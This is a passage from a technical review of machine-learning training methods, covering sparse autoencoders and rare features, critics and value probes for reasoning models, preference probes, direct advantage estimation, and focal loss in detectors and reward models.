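So far each feature has been a single direction, which needs one latent, but some features may need more than one dimension. The time of day, for instance, could lie on a circle, with midnight next to both 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. An SAE can represent such a circle with a few latents, or with dozens that each fire on a short arc. Michaud and colleagues call the second solution tiling. In their experiments with an artificial circle, adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly, because fewer had to be active at once to reconstruct each point well.

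This creates competition for latents. If feature $i$ has frequency $p_i$ and its loss with $n_i$ latents is $L_i(n_i)$, the best SAE chooses the numbers $n_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

Suppose a curved feature appears on 10% of inputs and its loss falls as $n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is the number of latents representing it. Going from 100 latents to 101 lowers the average loss by $0.1 \times (100^{-0.5} - 101^{-0.5})$, or about 0.00005. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, learning a new feature of size 1 that appears once in 20,000 inputs would lower the loss by about the same amount. If the new feature is rarer than that, the SAE lowers its loss more by adding the 101st latent to the curved feature.

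Whether this matters at scale depends on $\alpha$, the exponent that describes how quickly features become rarer, and $\beta$, the exponent in a tiling loss of $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large finds five times as many features. In one simulation, where only the most frequent feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

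There is little evidence that real SAEs tile features this way, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, low enough for tiling to be a problem. But real features usually vary in strength as well as direction. When the artificial features also varied in strength, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, so a circle, which spans two dimensions, would take about four. They regard this as probably the best argument that tiling isn't a serious problem.

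Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less reliable. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, they measured how the frequency of latents falls with rank and found exponents of $-0.57$ and $-0.74$, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured values would make $\alpha$ negative and put these SAEs outside the harmful range. Latent frequencies also don't reliably indicate feature frequencies, partly because tiling would distort them.

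Tiling should be detectable, because latents that tile the same curve point in nearly the same direction. Gemma Scope has few such near-duplicates. One SAE with about 262,000 latents had a small group of them, but in each case the neighbouring latent was dead, meaning it never fired. In an SAE trained on the image model Inception-v1, a sizeable share of latents had a very close neighbour. These might be plain copies, which the loss barely penalises.

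### Training on a chosen subdomain

One way to make a rare feature matter more is to raise its frequency. If a physics concept appears only in physics texts and these make up 1% of the data, training on them alone multiplies the concept's frequency, and therefore its $p\,m^2$, by a hundred.

Muhamed and colleagues did this in 2024 with what they call specialised SAEs. They started from a small sample of physics papers, retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general web corpus, and fine-tuned an existing SAE on that text. The specialised SAE reconstructed physics text better than the same SAE fine-tuned on the whole corpus, and it had latents associated with more of the rare physics words.

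They then tried specialised SAEs on a classifier meant to recognise professions from short biographies. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers used SAE latents to find and remove the gender information. Accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, such as male nurses, was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. Also retraining the classifier nearly closed the gap, with accuracies of 89.0% and 89.5%.

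Specialisation made a more lasting difference when dictionaries were cut to an eighth of their size. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was then 57.1% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. But only the specialised SAEs had received extra training after the cut, and some of the recovery might have come from any extra training. Gender is also not a rare concept in biographies.

A practical limitation is that someone has to choose the subdomain. An SAE specialised in toxic language may be good at finding unusual kinds of toxicity, but choosing the subdomain in advance loses part of the original appeal of SAEs, which was that they could find features nobody had thought to look for.

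Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. Tilted risk minimisation replaces the average loss over a batch of $n$ examples with

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,t L_i}\right),$$

which gives each example's gradient a weight proportional to $e^{tL_i}$. If one input in a batch of 10,000 has a loss of 10 and the rest have a loss of 1, setting $t = 1$ raises that input's weight from 0.01% to 45%. An input with a missed deception feature, whose large error vanishes in the ordinary average, would now get a lot of attention.

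When $t$ was set so high that only the worst error in each batch mattered, an SAE for a tiny language model trained on children's stories reconstructed rare words better, but its average error rose slightly. Some latents became broader, covering common and rare concepts together, while others specialised in rare ones. Muhamed and colleagues consider such an SAE better for detecting that something unusual is present but worse for controlling it precisely. They still prefer it to using the reconstruction error as a warning sign, because the error mixes all the missing features together and doesn't show which one is present.

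### A reweighted loss with a different purpose

The reweighted SAE of Cui and colleagues does almost the opposite of what a remedy for neglected features would do. It multiplies the error in each dimension of the activation vector by a weight $\gamma_i$ before squaring. The theory calls for smaller weights on dimensions where many features interfere. Because nobody can observe this interference directly, Cui and colleagues use variance as a stand-in and give high-variance dimensions more weight.

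With $\gamma_i$ equal to the variance, a dimension with twice the variance of another gets four times the weight on its squared error. If the SAE explains the same fraction of the variance in both, the higher-variance dimension already has twice the squared error, so it contributes eight times as much to the loss as the other. This weighting makes a subtle feature even less worth learning if the feature lies mainly in low-variance dimensions.

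The reweighted loss raised interpretability scores in all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, by between 0.8 and 6.9 points and by 3.8 on average. But the score measures how predictable the latents are from a description, and an SAE can do well with latents for common concepts only. Korznikov and colleagues' constrained dictionaries came within two points of normal ones on a similar score. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the SAE found more of the true features, let alone the rare ones.

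### Taking frequency out of the update

BeFOND, a method from Vafaii and colleagues in October 2026, addresses the problem most directly. It makes the dictionary learn rare features faster without changing how often they occur. If a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs and doesn't overlap with others, the error in its dictionary direction shrinks as $e^{-\eta p t}$ under the ordinary gradient with learning rate $\eta$, much like the error on the rare input $c$ in the linear model. Under the natural gradient, the error shrinks as $e^{-\eta t}$, however rare the feature is. The natural gradient divides the ordinary one by the Fisher information, which measures how much a change in the parameters alters the model's predictions. Changing the direction of a rare feature alters few predictions, so its Fisher information is proportional to $p$, and dividing by it cancels the $p$ in the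 ordinary gradient.

Ordinary gradient descent takes at least 10,000 times as long to learn a feature active on 0.001% of inputs as one active on 10%. Adam reduces this ratio, but in an idealised analysis by Vafaii and colleagues it is still at least 100, the square root of 10,000. Sign descent did better in a model by Kunstner and colleagues, but that model used exact gradients. With small batches, Adam divides the gradient by a quantity set by noise, and that noise grows only with the square root of a feature's frequency.

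The cancellation is exact only while the inferred activations stay fixed and the model's prior over which latents fire together matches what it infers. Neither condition quite holds in training, so the benefit has to be shown by experiment.

Vafaii and colleagues used an artificial benchmark with 16,384 features, the same number of latents, and 768 dimensions. The table gives the F1 score for detecting the least frequent quarter of the features and the number of dead latents. The retuned versions use adjusted sparsity and learning rates, plus extra measures to prevent dead latents.

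| Method | Rare-feature F1 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU, retuned | 0.73 | 367 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, retuned | 0.59 | 504 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| Matryoshka, retuned | 0.85 | 495 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | 0 |

BeFOND scored much higher than the other methods, but the retuned results are just as important. Nearly half of the latents in JumpReLU's original dictionary never fired. Fixing that and adjusting the other settings almost quadrupled its score on rare features, without changing the kind of loss or using a natural gradient. One of the changes, resampling, redirects dead latents toward whatever the current reconstruction is missing. Much of the apparent bias against rare features may therefore come from unused latents and poor settings. The retuned results come from single runs, but the gains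 are too large for that to matter much.

BeFOND changes both the learning rule and the inference method. Instead of using an encoder, it finds the active latents through repeated steps in which overlapping latents suppress one another. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each from the input before choosing the next, reached 0.82 without the natural gradient, so better inference probably accounts for some of BeFOND's lead.

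An ablation gives some evidence that the learning rule itself helps. With natural gradients for both inference and learning, the method exceeded an F1 of 0.28 on rare features within 1,000 updates. The version that kept natural inference but learned its dictionary with ordinary gradients was still below that after 100,000. Each version had its own tuned settings, which may have affected the comparison, but tuning is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference in the number of updates.

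The benchmark's rarest features appear about once in 2,000 inputs, much more often than a concept seen once in a billion tokens. Vafaii and colleagues tested concept detection and causal editing on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, but did not test rare features specifically. With 524,288 latents and 50 million training tokens, BeFOND scored 0.789 on single-latent detection, against 0.774 for the best conventional SAE with the same training budget. On editing, it scored 0.827 against 0.748. It also beat Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 160 times as much data. BeFOND currently takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same data.

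## Value probes and critics: question difficulty hides the effect of single steps

A value probe or critic has one dominant source of easy variance, which is that some questions are much easier than others. Suppose a language model attempts each question many times. An attempt earns a reward $R$ of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the model's success rate on the question. The variance of the reward splits into a part between questions and a part within them:

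$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}(p) + \text{E}[\,p(1-p)\,].$$

If the model solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average reward is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25. Each question's success rate is 0.4 from the average, so the variance between questions is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The variance within questions is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy or hard, and predicts 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly, explains $0.16/0.25 = 64\%$ of the variance.

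The probe's AUROC is also high. Easy questions supply 90% of the correct attempts and 10% of the wrong ones, so a random correct attempt outscores a random wrong one 81% of the time and ties with it 18% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 0.90. But two attempts at the same question always tie, because the probe has no information about any reasoning step.

The other 0.09 comes from the steps. Let $V_t$ be the chance that an attempt will succeed, given its first $t$ steps. It starts at $p$ and ends at 0 or 1. For a fixed model, the changes in $V_t$ average zero and are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance within questions. If an answer has 100 equally important steps, each contributes 0.0009, or 0.36% of the reward's variance. Each change is also the step's advantage, which is how much better the step is than the model's average step from the same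 point.

### Critics that fail to rank steps

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, trains a critic alongside the model. The usual loss is the squared error between the critic's predictions and the final reward, so every position in an answer has the same target. The best prediction at each position is still $V_t$, but the loss has no term for the difference between neighbouring predictions.

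*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested how well such critics judge steps in mathematical answers. It made a Monte Carlo estimate of each partial answer's true value by having the language model complete the answer 256 times and counting the share of correct results. The critics explained 70 to 90% of the variance in true values, which is good by the usual measure, but a critic that recognised only question difficulty could do as well. In the example with easy and hard questions, if information about the outcome arrives evenly, then on average half of the 0.09 variance within each question has emerged, and such a critic explains $0.16/(0.16+0.045) = 78\%$.

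Kazemnejad and colleagues then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest score. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The critic of a 7-billion-parameter model was near that level for most of training and improved only slightly. Monte Carlo estimates from nine completions picked the best step far more reliably.

The critic's errors grew as an answer progressed, while the Monte Carlo errors shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorised early steps, which resemble its training data more than later ones do. The variance split suggests another reason, which is that only question difficulty can be predicted at the start of an answer, and the effects of individual steps accumulate later. Monte Carlo estimates improve because the outcome becomes more settled. With nine completions, their standard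 error is about 0.17 when the answer has a 50% chance of success and zero when success is certain.

Replacing the critic with these estimates raised test accuracy for both models on both datasets. Generating the completions made each training iteration take about twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model and five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. Even so, the method reached PPO's best accuracy on competition mathematics in about two thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model and one third with the smaller. Training also used the values differently, taking the difference between successive values instead of the final reward minus the critic's prediction, so better estimates may not account for the whole gain.

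### A critic that adds up changes

The *TPPO* study of October 2026 found the same weakness in newer models. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and examined its critic at five checkpoints. For eight answers to each of 64 questions, they made Monte Carlo estimates of the chance of success at nine points in the answer, with 128 completions per point. Between neighbouring points, the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the Monte Carlo estimate 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last.

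A figure below 50% suggests a systematic error, not just a lack of information. Perhaps the true chances usually rise slowly and occasionally fall sharply, while the critic's predictions drift down. The paper doesn't test this.

The proposed remedy, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), builds each prediction from a running total. It relies on Bayes' rule. If $a_t$ is the next token and $s_t$ the text before it, then

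$$\ln\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} - \ln\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} = \ln\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}.$$

Suppose an attempt has an even chance of success and the model writes a token that is three times as likely in a successful continuation as in a failed one. The odds of success rise from 1 to 3, and the chance of success rises from 50% to 75%. Another such token raises the odds to 9 and the chance to 90%. Each of these tokens adds the same amount, log 3, to the log-odds.

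The TPPO critic therefore outputs one number $f_i$ per position, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability:

$$\hat V_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f_1+\dots+f_t)}}.$$

The cumulative critic learns to predict the same target as a standard critic, using cross-entropy on the final rewards, and needs no labels for individual steps. Changing $f_i$ changes every prediction from position $i$ onwards, so its gradient sums the errors at those positions. A standard critic could in principle make the same predictions, but it has to estimate the question's difficulty again at every position, while the cumulative critic can carry that estimate forward and add only what is new.

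To isolate the effect of this design, Wang and colleagues froze the language model and trained different critics on it. A standard critic with cross-entropy got the direction of change right 50.7% of the time, and the cumulative critic got it right 52.7% of the time. For changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 51.1% and 53.9%. The 95% intervals overlap slightly in both comparisons.

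The gains in task performance were much larger. The table gives average accuracy in percent on mathematics problems. GRPO, a popular alternative, has no critic. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward for several answers to the same question and gives every token in an answer the same credit.

| Model | Answers per question | PPO | GRPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
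| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 37.4 | – | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 54.0 | – | 64.1 |

GRPO's comparison removes the variance between questions without learning anything about steps, and it still did slightly better than PPO, so whatever the standard critic had learned about steps apparently helped very little. TPPO also beat PPO by an average of 7.0 points across five programming benchmarks. On a small Llama model, it narrowly beat GRPO, 19.9 to 19.0.

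### Why a small gain in direction came with a large gain in scores

A gain of two or three points in sign accuracy seems too small to explain a gain of seven or eight points on mathematics problems. This may be partly because sign accuracy counts a trivial change as much as a decisive one. At the last checkpoint of the PPO run, only a third of the intervals had a change larger than one standard error, so a critic could be right about most of the steps that matter and still score not far above 50%. Small improvements in credit assignment could also add up over a long training run.

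But some of the gain probably comes from predicting the level of the value more accurately. In the main experiments, the advantage estimate for a token is $R - \hat V_t$, so errors in the predicted level add noise to the updates even when the critic correctly predicts whether each step raises or lowers the value. The TPPO critic's values were closer to the Monte Carlo estimates at every position tested, and the language model's gradients were smaller during training.

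An ablation supports this explanation. Switching a standard critic from squared error to cross-entropy improved the language model's accuracy, but in the frozen-model comparison the same switch barely changed how often the critic got the direction right (50.5% and 50.7%). So task scores can rise without better judgments of steps. Adding the cumulative design raised accuracy further, but that design deteriorated early when trained with squared error, so the loss mattered too.

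Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO improved the sign accuracy of the estimated advantages by 15 to 20 points over the last four checkpoints. This is weak evidence that the critic learned the effect of single steps, because a critic that always predicted 0.5 would get the same benefit. Whenever $\hat V_t$ lies between 0 and 1, $R - \hat V_t$ is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. TPPO's outputs always lie in that range, but a critic trained with squared error can predict values outside it.

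Better evidence comes from a test in which the update for most segments of an answer used only the predicted change across the segment, which cancels any constant error in the predicted level. TPPO still outperformed PPO, so the predicted changes were probably useful, even if they don't explain the whole gain.

The critic's outputs suggest that it doesn't cleanly separate the question's difficulty from the effects of the steps. Its first output, computed after it had read the question, averaged $-0.027$ with a standard deviation of 0.005. If those figures cover a typical mix of questions, its initial estimate was about 49% for nearly all of them. Later outputs must then have combined information about difficulty with the effects of steps. A version with a separate output layer for the first position varied much more between answers, but its training was less stable.

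### Value probes and dopamine probes

Xu and colleagues used a different training method to keep question difficulty from dominating their value probe, a small two-layer network. Temporal-difference (TD) training compares each of its predictions with the next one, and only the last with the reward. Apart from a discount factor very close to 1, the loss for an answer with $T$ tokens is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat V_t - \hat V_{t-1})^2 + (R - \hat V_T)^2.$$

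Xu and colleagues argue that this enforces consistency from step to step, unlike direct fitting to the final reward.

The easy-and-hard example casts doubt on that argument. A probe that predicts 0.9 or 0.1 throughout an answer has no TD error until the reward arrives, when its average squared error is 0.09. The true values change along the way, and the squares of those changes also add up to 0.09 on average. The TD loss is therefore the same for a probe that predicts the true value at every step as for one that uses only the question. Direct fitting gives the two probes different losses. If information arrives evenly over an answer, the average squared error is 0.09 for the question-only probe and 0.045 for the one that predicts the true values.

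A probe trained with TD can still learn the effect of single steps, because most implementations treat the later prediction as a fixed target when they compute the gradient. But a low TD loss is no evidence that the probe has learned this effect.

The tests of the value probe don't settle the matter either. The main test takes the probe's prediction from the question alone, before the model starts to answer. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length. For the smallest model, length did better than the probe on both benchmarks. At the end of the answer, the probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.8, but that test also mixed different questions. Such mixing can be misleading, because the AUROC of Bulut's rebuilt probe fell to chance when the comparison was between attempts at the same problem.

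Xu and colleagues trained a second probe on changes in value. They call it a dopamine probe, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected reward. Its target for each paragraph of an answer is the Monte Carlo value at the end of the paragraph minus the value at the start. The inputs are the paragraph's average activations, after subtracting each activation's mean over the whole answer and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes any signal of question difficulty that stays constant throughout the answer.

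They trained and tested only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes, averaged over layers, was 0.281. It was 0.152 with a threshold of 0.1, 0.267 with 0.2 and 0.193 with 0.4. A higher threshold removes changes that may be mostly sampling noise, but leaves fewer examples. Because the test paragraphs also change with the threshold, these correlations don't show which probe would be best on the same data. They also don't show how well any of the probes would judge ordinary steps, most of which change the chance of success very little.

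The dopamine probe was still useful for choosing between steps. At the end of each paragraph, a language model proposed four continuations and the probe picked one. With the probe, accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, averaged 72.3% over three models. Picking at random gave 66.1%, and the best competing method, which asks the model how likely a candidate is to be correct, gave 67.3%. A probe trained on MATH500 also helped on simpler school problems, where it reached 94.4%, compared with 90.7% for random picking. The four candidates all answer the same question, so the probe could not have chosen between them by question difficulty alone.

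Xu and colleagues also found that fewer than 1% of activation dimensions were enough for either probe. Zeroing the value probe's top 1% in one early layer at a time cut accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, while zeroing random dimensions had almost no effect. They call these experiments preliminary. Probes trained on different answers might select different dimensions, and the chosen dimensions might overlap with those that have very large activations. They haven't tested models above 32 billion parameters or open-ended tasks without a clear reward, and they expect the probes may need retraining when the language model changes substantially.

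### Preference probes and topic

A probe for a model's preferences can fail in much the same way, except that the easy variance comes from topic rather than question difficulty. If a model usually chooses coding tasks over harmful requests, a probe can predict many of its choices from the kind of task alone, without finding any representation of how favourably the model evaluates each task.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks. From these choices they computed a utility for each task, which is higher the more often the model chooses that task over others. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from each model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When they held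 out each of 14 topics in turn and tested the probe on it, the correlations fell to 0.834 and 0.872.

For comparison, they trained a text-only baseline on the same utilities. Its inputs came from a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a text is about but has no access to the choosing model's activations. The activation probes beat this baseline, and by more on unseen topics. This suggests that the probes capture more than topic, but the activations of a larger model may simply represent the tasks in more detail. The correlations on unseen topics also pool all 14 topics, so differences between topics still contribute to them. Correlations within each topic would be a stricter test.

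Changing the preference while keeping the task the same gives stronger evidence. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful tasks, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and supplied a response that carried out the task. With Gemma's default persona, the probe scored the harmful version 4.52 lower on average. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the probe scored it 1.15 higher. The text-only baseline processed the same conversations, including the persona prompt, but still scored the harmful version lower, by 3.23 with the default persona and 1.01 with the evil one. The baseline could respond to instructions, since telling the model to lie reversed the baseline's scores for true and false statements.

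Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may contain some evaluative information, since it was trained on the same utilities. That would make it harder to beat, but the probe's margin over it doesn't measure how much of the probe's accuracy comes from evaluation. The results also vary between models. Adding the probe's direction to Gemma's activations strongly changed which task it chose, but doing the same with Qwen had no comparable effect. A probe trained on Qwen's default persona also failed to predict the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic.

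### Learning the advantage directly

The dopamine probe needs many extra completions to obtain its targets. Direct advantage estimation learns differences from ordinary outcomes instead. It starts from an identity. For a text answer with a single final reward,

$$R = V_0 + \sum_t A_t,$$

where $V_0$ is the chance of success before the first step and $A_t$ is the advantage of step $t$. Across the easy and hard questions, $V_0$ supplies the variance of 0.16 and the advantages together supply the 0.09.

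*Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why the advantage can be easier to learn than the expected total. In a game of 128 steps, moving up earns one point and moving down earns none, and neither move affects the rest of the game. For a player who moves up half the time, the expected total is 64.5 after a first move up and 63.5 after a first move down. If the player later learns to move up 90% of the time after the first step, these totals rise to 115.3 and 114.3. A model of the total has to relearn both numbers, although moving up first is still worth one point more than moving down.

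Their method fits the estimated advantages $\hat A$ to whole outcomes. In the case of a single final reward, it minimises

$$\text{E}\Big[\big(R - \hat V_0 - \sum_t \hat A(s_t,a_t)\big)^2\Big], \qquad \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat A(s,a) = 0,$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. The constraint makes the estimated advantages average zero in every situation. Without it, the model could set $\hat V_0$ to 0.5 for an easy question and spread the missing 0.4 evenly over the steps, with no increase in the loss. TPPO's critic has no such constraint, which may be why its later outputs absorb question difficulty. Pan and colleagues prove that the constrained minimum gives the true advantage of every action that the data can reach.

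Discarding the level altogether doesn't work in general. Suppose one action always earns a point two steps later, another earns nothing, and there are no choices in between. The immediate reward is zero for both actions, and the advantage at the next step is also zero because only one action is possible there. A method that learns advantages only from the immediate reward and the next advantage would therefore rate the two actions equally. To tell them apart, it needs either the full outcome or an estimate of the level.

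On Atari games, Pan and colleagues compared direct estimation with generalised advantage estimation, the standard approach in PPO, which derives advantages from a learned value function. With the standard network, direct estimation had a higher average score during training in 32 games and a lower one in 10. In another 7, the scores were too close to separate the methods. In a version of the 128-step game, direct estimation did worse early in training and better later. Its updates relied entirely on the learned advantages, which were still inaccurate at the start.

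The idea also works when the training data come from a different policy. Tang, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *VA-learning as a more efficient alternative to Q-learning*, learned advantages and values separately and needed less experience on Atari than Q-learning, which predicts the expected total reward for each action. In 2024, Pan and Schölkopf added a term for luck in the environment to direct advantage estimation, so that the method doesn't credit an action for a fortunate accident. In *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they reduced the computation this term needs and extended the method to settings where the player can't observe everything. Their system matched Rainbow, an established Atari method, with a tenth of the data, although it also used a deeper network and a memory of past observations.

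None of these experiments used language models. Text generation is simpler in one way, because the chosen token determines the next state, so the luck term is zero. But an answer can contain thousands of tokens and receive a single reward, so the data determine only the sum of the advantages. Many assignments of credit can fit a limited number of answers almost equally well, and the constraint rules out only those whose advantages don't average zero at each position.

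## Reweighting the loss toward hard examples

Reweighting keeps the data and the targets as they are and multiplies each example's loss by a weight. The weight can depend on the example's class, as in the spam probes trained on a handful of positives, or on the distance between two responses, as in NormBT. Focal loss, the best-known method, bases it on how well the model currently predicts the example. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the focal loss is

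$$-(1-p)^\gamma \ln p.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 2$, the loss is divided by 100 for an example whose correct class gets a probability of 0.9, and by 4 for one whose correct class gets 0.5, while a badly misclassified example keeps nearly all of its loss. No example's loss increases, but hard examples make up a larger share of the total because the losses on easy examples shrink more.

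### Origin in object detection

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) presents focal loss, designed for detectors that check about 100,000 locations in an image in a single pass. Nearly all of these locations contain only background, most of which is easy to recognise. Each easy location adds only a small loss, but together these can exceed the losses on the few objects.

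Their network diverged under plain cross-entropy until they set its initial estimate of the probability of an object to 1%. It then scored 30.2 in average precision, the standard measure for detectors, which runs from 0 to 100. Giving objects more weight than background raised the score to 31.1 at best, while focal loss with an exponent of 2 raised it to 34.0. An exponent of 5 was too strong and gave 32.2. With a larger network, focal loss reached 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best version of hard example mining, which trains only on the locations with the highest losses.

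The background being easy seems to have mattered more than objects being rare. Weights of 0.999 for objects and 0.001 for background, which would roughly offset an imbalance of 1 to 1,000, lowered the score to 25.1. Once focal loss had shrunk the easy background losses, the best weights were 0.25 for objects and 0.75 for background, so the rare class needed less weight than the common one.

The exact formula matters little. Lin and colleagues also multiplied the network's scores by four, computed a class-weighted cross-entropy, and divided the result by four, which reached 33.9. For the network's last layer, this is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy with a higher learning rate and a larger starting scale. Part of focal loss's benefit may therefore come from how training proceeds rather than from a better objective.

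Detection also has cleaner labels than most preference data. The labels come from boxes drawn around objects, and training skips locations that overlap a box too much to count as background but too little to count as the object.

### A worked example with preference pairs

Suppose a reward model assigns the correct ordering a probability of 0.99 on each of 990 easy pairs and 0.5 on each of 10 subtle pairs. Under cross-entropy, the easy pairs contribute $990 \times 0.01005 = 9.95$ to the loss and the subtle pairs contribute $10 \times 0.693 = 6.93$, or 41% of the total. Under focal loss with an exponent of 2, the easy pairs contribute 0.001 and the subtle pairs contribute 1.73, or over 99% of the total.

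The same data might also contain 10 mislabelled pairs. The model assigns a high probability to the correct answer for each pair, so the recorded label gets only 0.01. These pairs would then account for 73% of the cross-entropy and 96% of the focal loss.

Training follows the gradient, though, and shares of the loss can differ a lot from shares of the gradient. Focal loss pushes a pair's margin with a force of

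$$(1-p)^\gamma\,(1 - p - \gamma p \ln p),$$

compared with $1-p$ for cross-entropy. The table gives each group's share of the loss and of the total push on the margins.

| Pairs | Loss, cross-entropy | Loss, focal | Push, cross-entropy | Push, focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 easy | 16% | 0.002% | 40% | 0.02% |
| 10 subtle | 11% | 3.7% | 20% | 22% |
| 10 mislabelled | 73% | 96% | 40% | 78% |

Focal loss removes the easy pairs' share of the loss, but nearly all of that share goes to the mislabelled pairs, and the subtle pairs gain two percentage points.

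If the mislabelled pairs are ordinary easy pairs with flipped labels, the same features drive the predictions on both groups. Under cross-entropy, the two groups' total gradients are equal and opposite ($990 \times 0.01 = 10 \times 0.99 = 9.9$), so the model's confidence stays at 0.99. Under focal loss, the mislabelled group's total gradient is thousands of times larger than the easy group's, so the model's confidence falls until the two balance again, at about 0.85. The subtle pairs then contribute 13% of the total gradient magnitude, compared with 20% under cross-entropy, so in this example one wrong label in a hundred is enough to cancel the advantage of focal loss.

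Lin and colleagues contrast focal loss with robust losses, which give outliers less weight to limit the damage from bad data. Focal loss gives outliers a larger share of the total loss, so it is safest where the labels are reliable. High-loss examples often have wrong labels. HaloGuard's developers, for example, concluded that most of the harmful prompts their models had missed were mislabeled.

### Focal losses in reward models

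In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test on preference data. They trained Gemma-2-27B on about 80,000 curated pairs with eight different losses. The table gives RewardBench accuracy (%) for four of them.

| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| Focal | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 | 93.6 |
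| InternLM2's focal variant | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 | 93.4 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 | 93.7 |

Focal loss did slightly better on Chat-Hard and Reasoning and worse on Chat, as expected from a loss that gives little weight to easy pairs. But the report gives no spread between runs, and a gain of 0.4 points is too small to rely on. The temperature variant, which divides the margin by a constant before computing the loss, had almost the same pattern of scores. It is similar to multiplying the scores in the detection experiment.

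Changing the training data made a much larger difference. The same 27-billion-parameter model scored 71.7% on Chat-Hard after training on a common mixture of 700,000 pairs, 87.5% after training on the 378,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues started from, and 91.4% after training on the subset they selected. Scores this high also leave a new loss little room to help, so the test is weaker evidence of how focal loss would perform on raw preference data.

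The InternLM2 variant comes from a family of language models whose developers adopted a focal loss for their reward model. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), the aim was to avoid overfitting to a large number of easy samples. The loss shrinks only for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. As Liu and colleagues write it, the factor is

$$\big(1 - 2\max(p - 0.5,\, 0)\big)^\gamma,$$

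so a pair at 0.5 keeps its full loss instead of a quarter of it. In the worked example, this would give the subtle pairs 13% of the loss and the mislabelled pairs 87%.

Oddly, with an exponent of 2, the formula makes the push on a pair jump from 0.5 when $p$ is just below 0.5 to 1.19 when it is just above. Training therefore pushes harder on a pair that the model barely ranks correctly than on one that it barely ranks wrongly. InternLM2 also penalised scores outside the range from $-5$ to 5. The formula in the Skywork comparison leaves out that penalty, so the comparison doesn't test the whole method.

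The success of a system trained with a focal loss doesn't show that the focal term helped. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) trained reward models with a focal Bradley-Terry loss, using exponents between 0.5 and 0.9. Its baselines used the same loss, and its ablations changed only how the model refines its internal vectors and combines them into a score.

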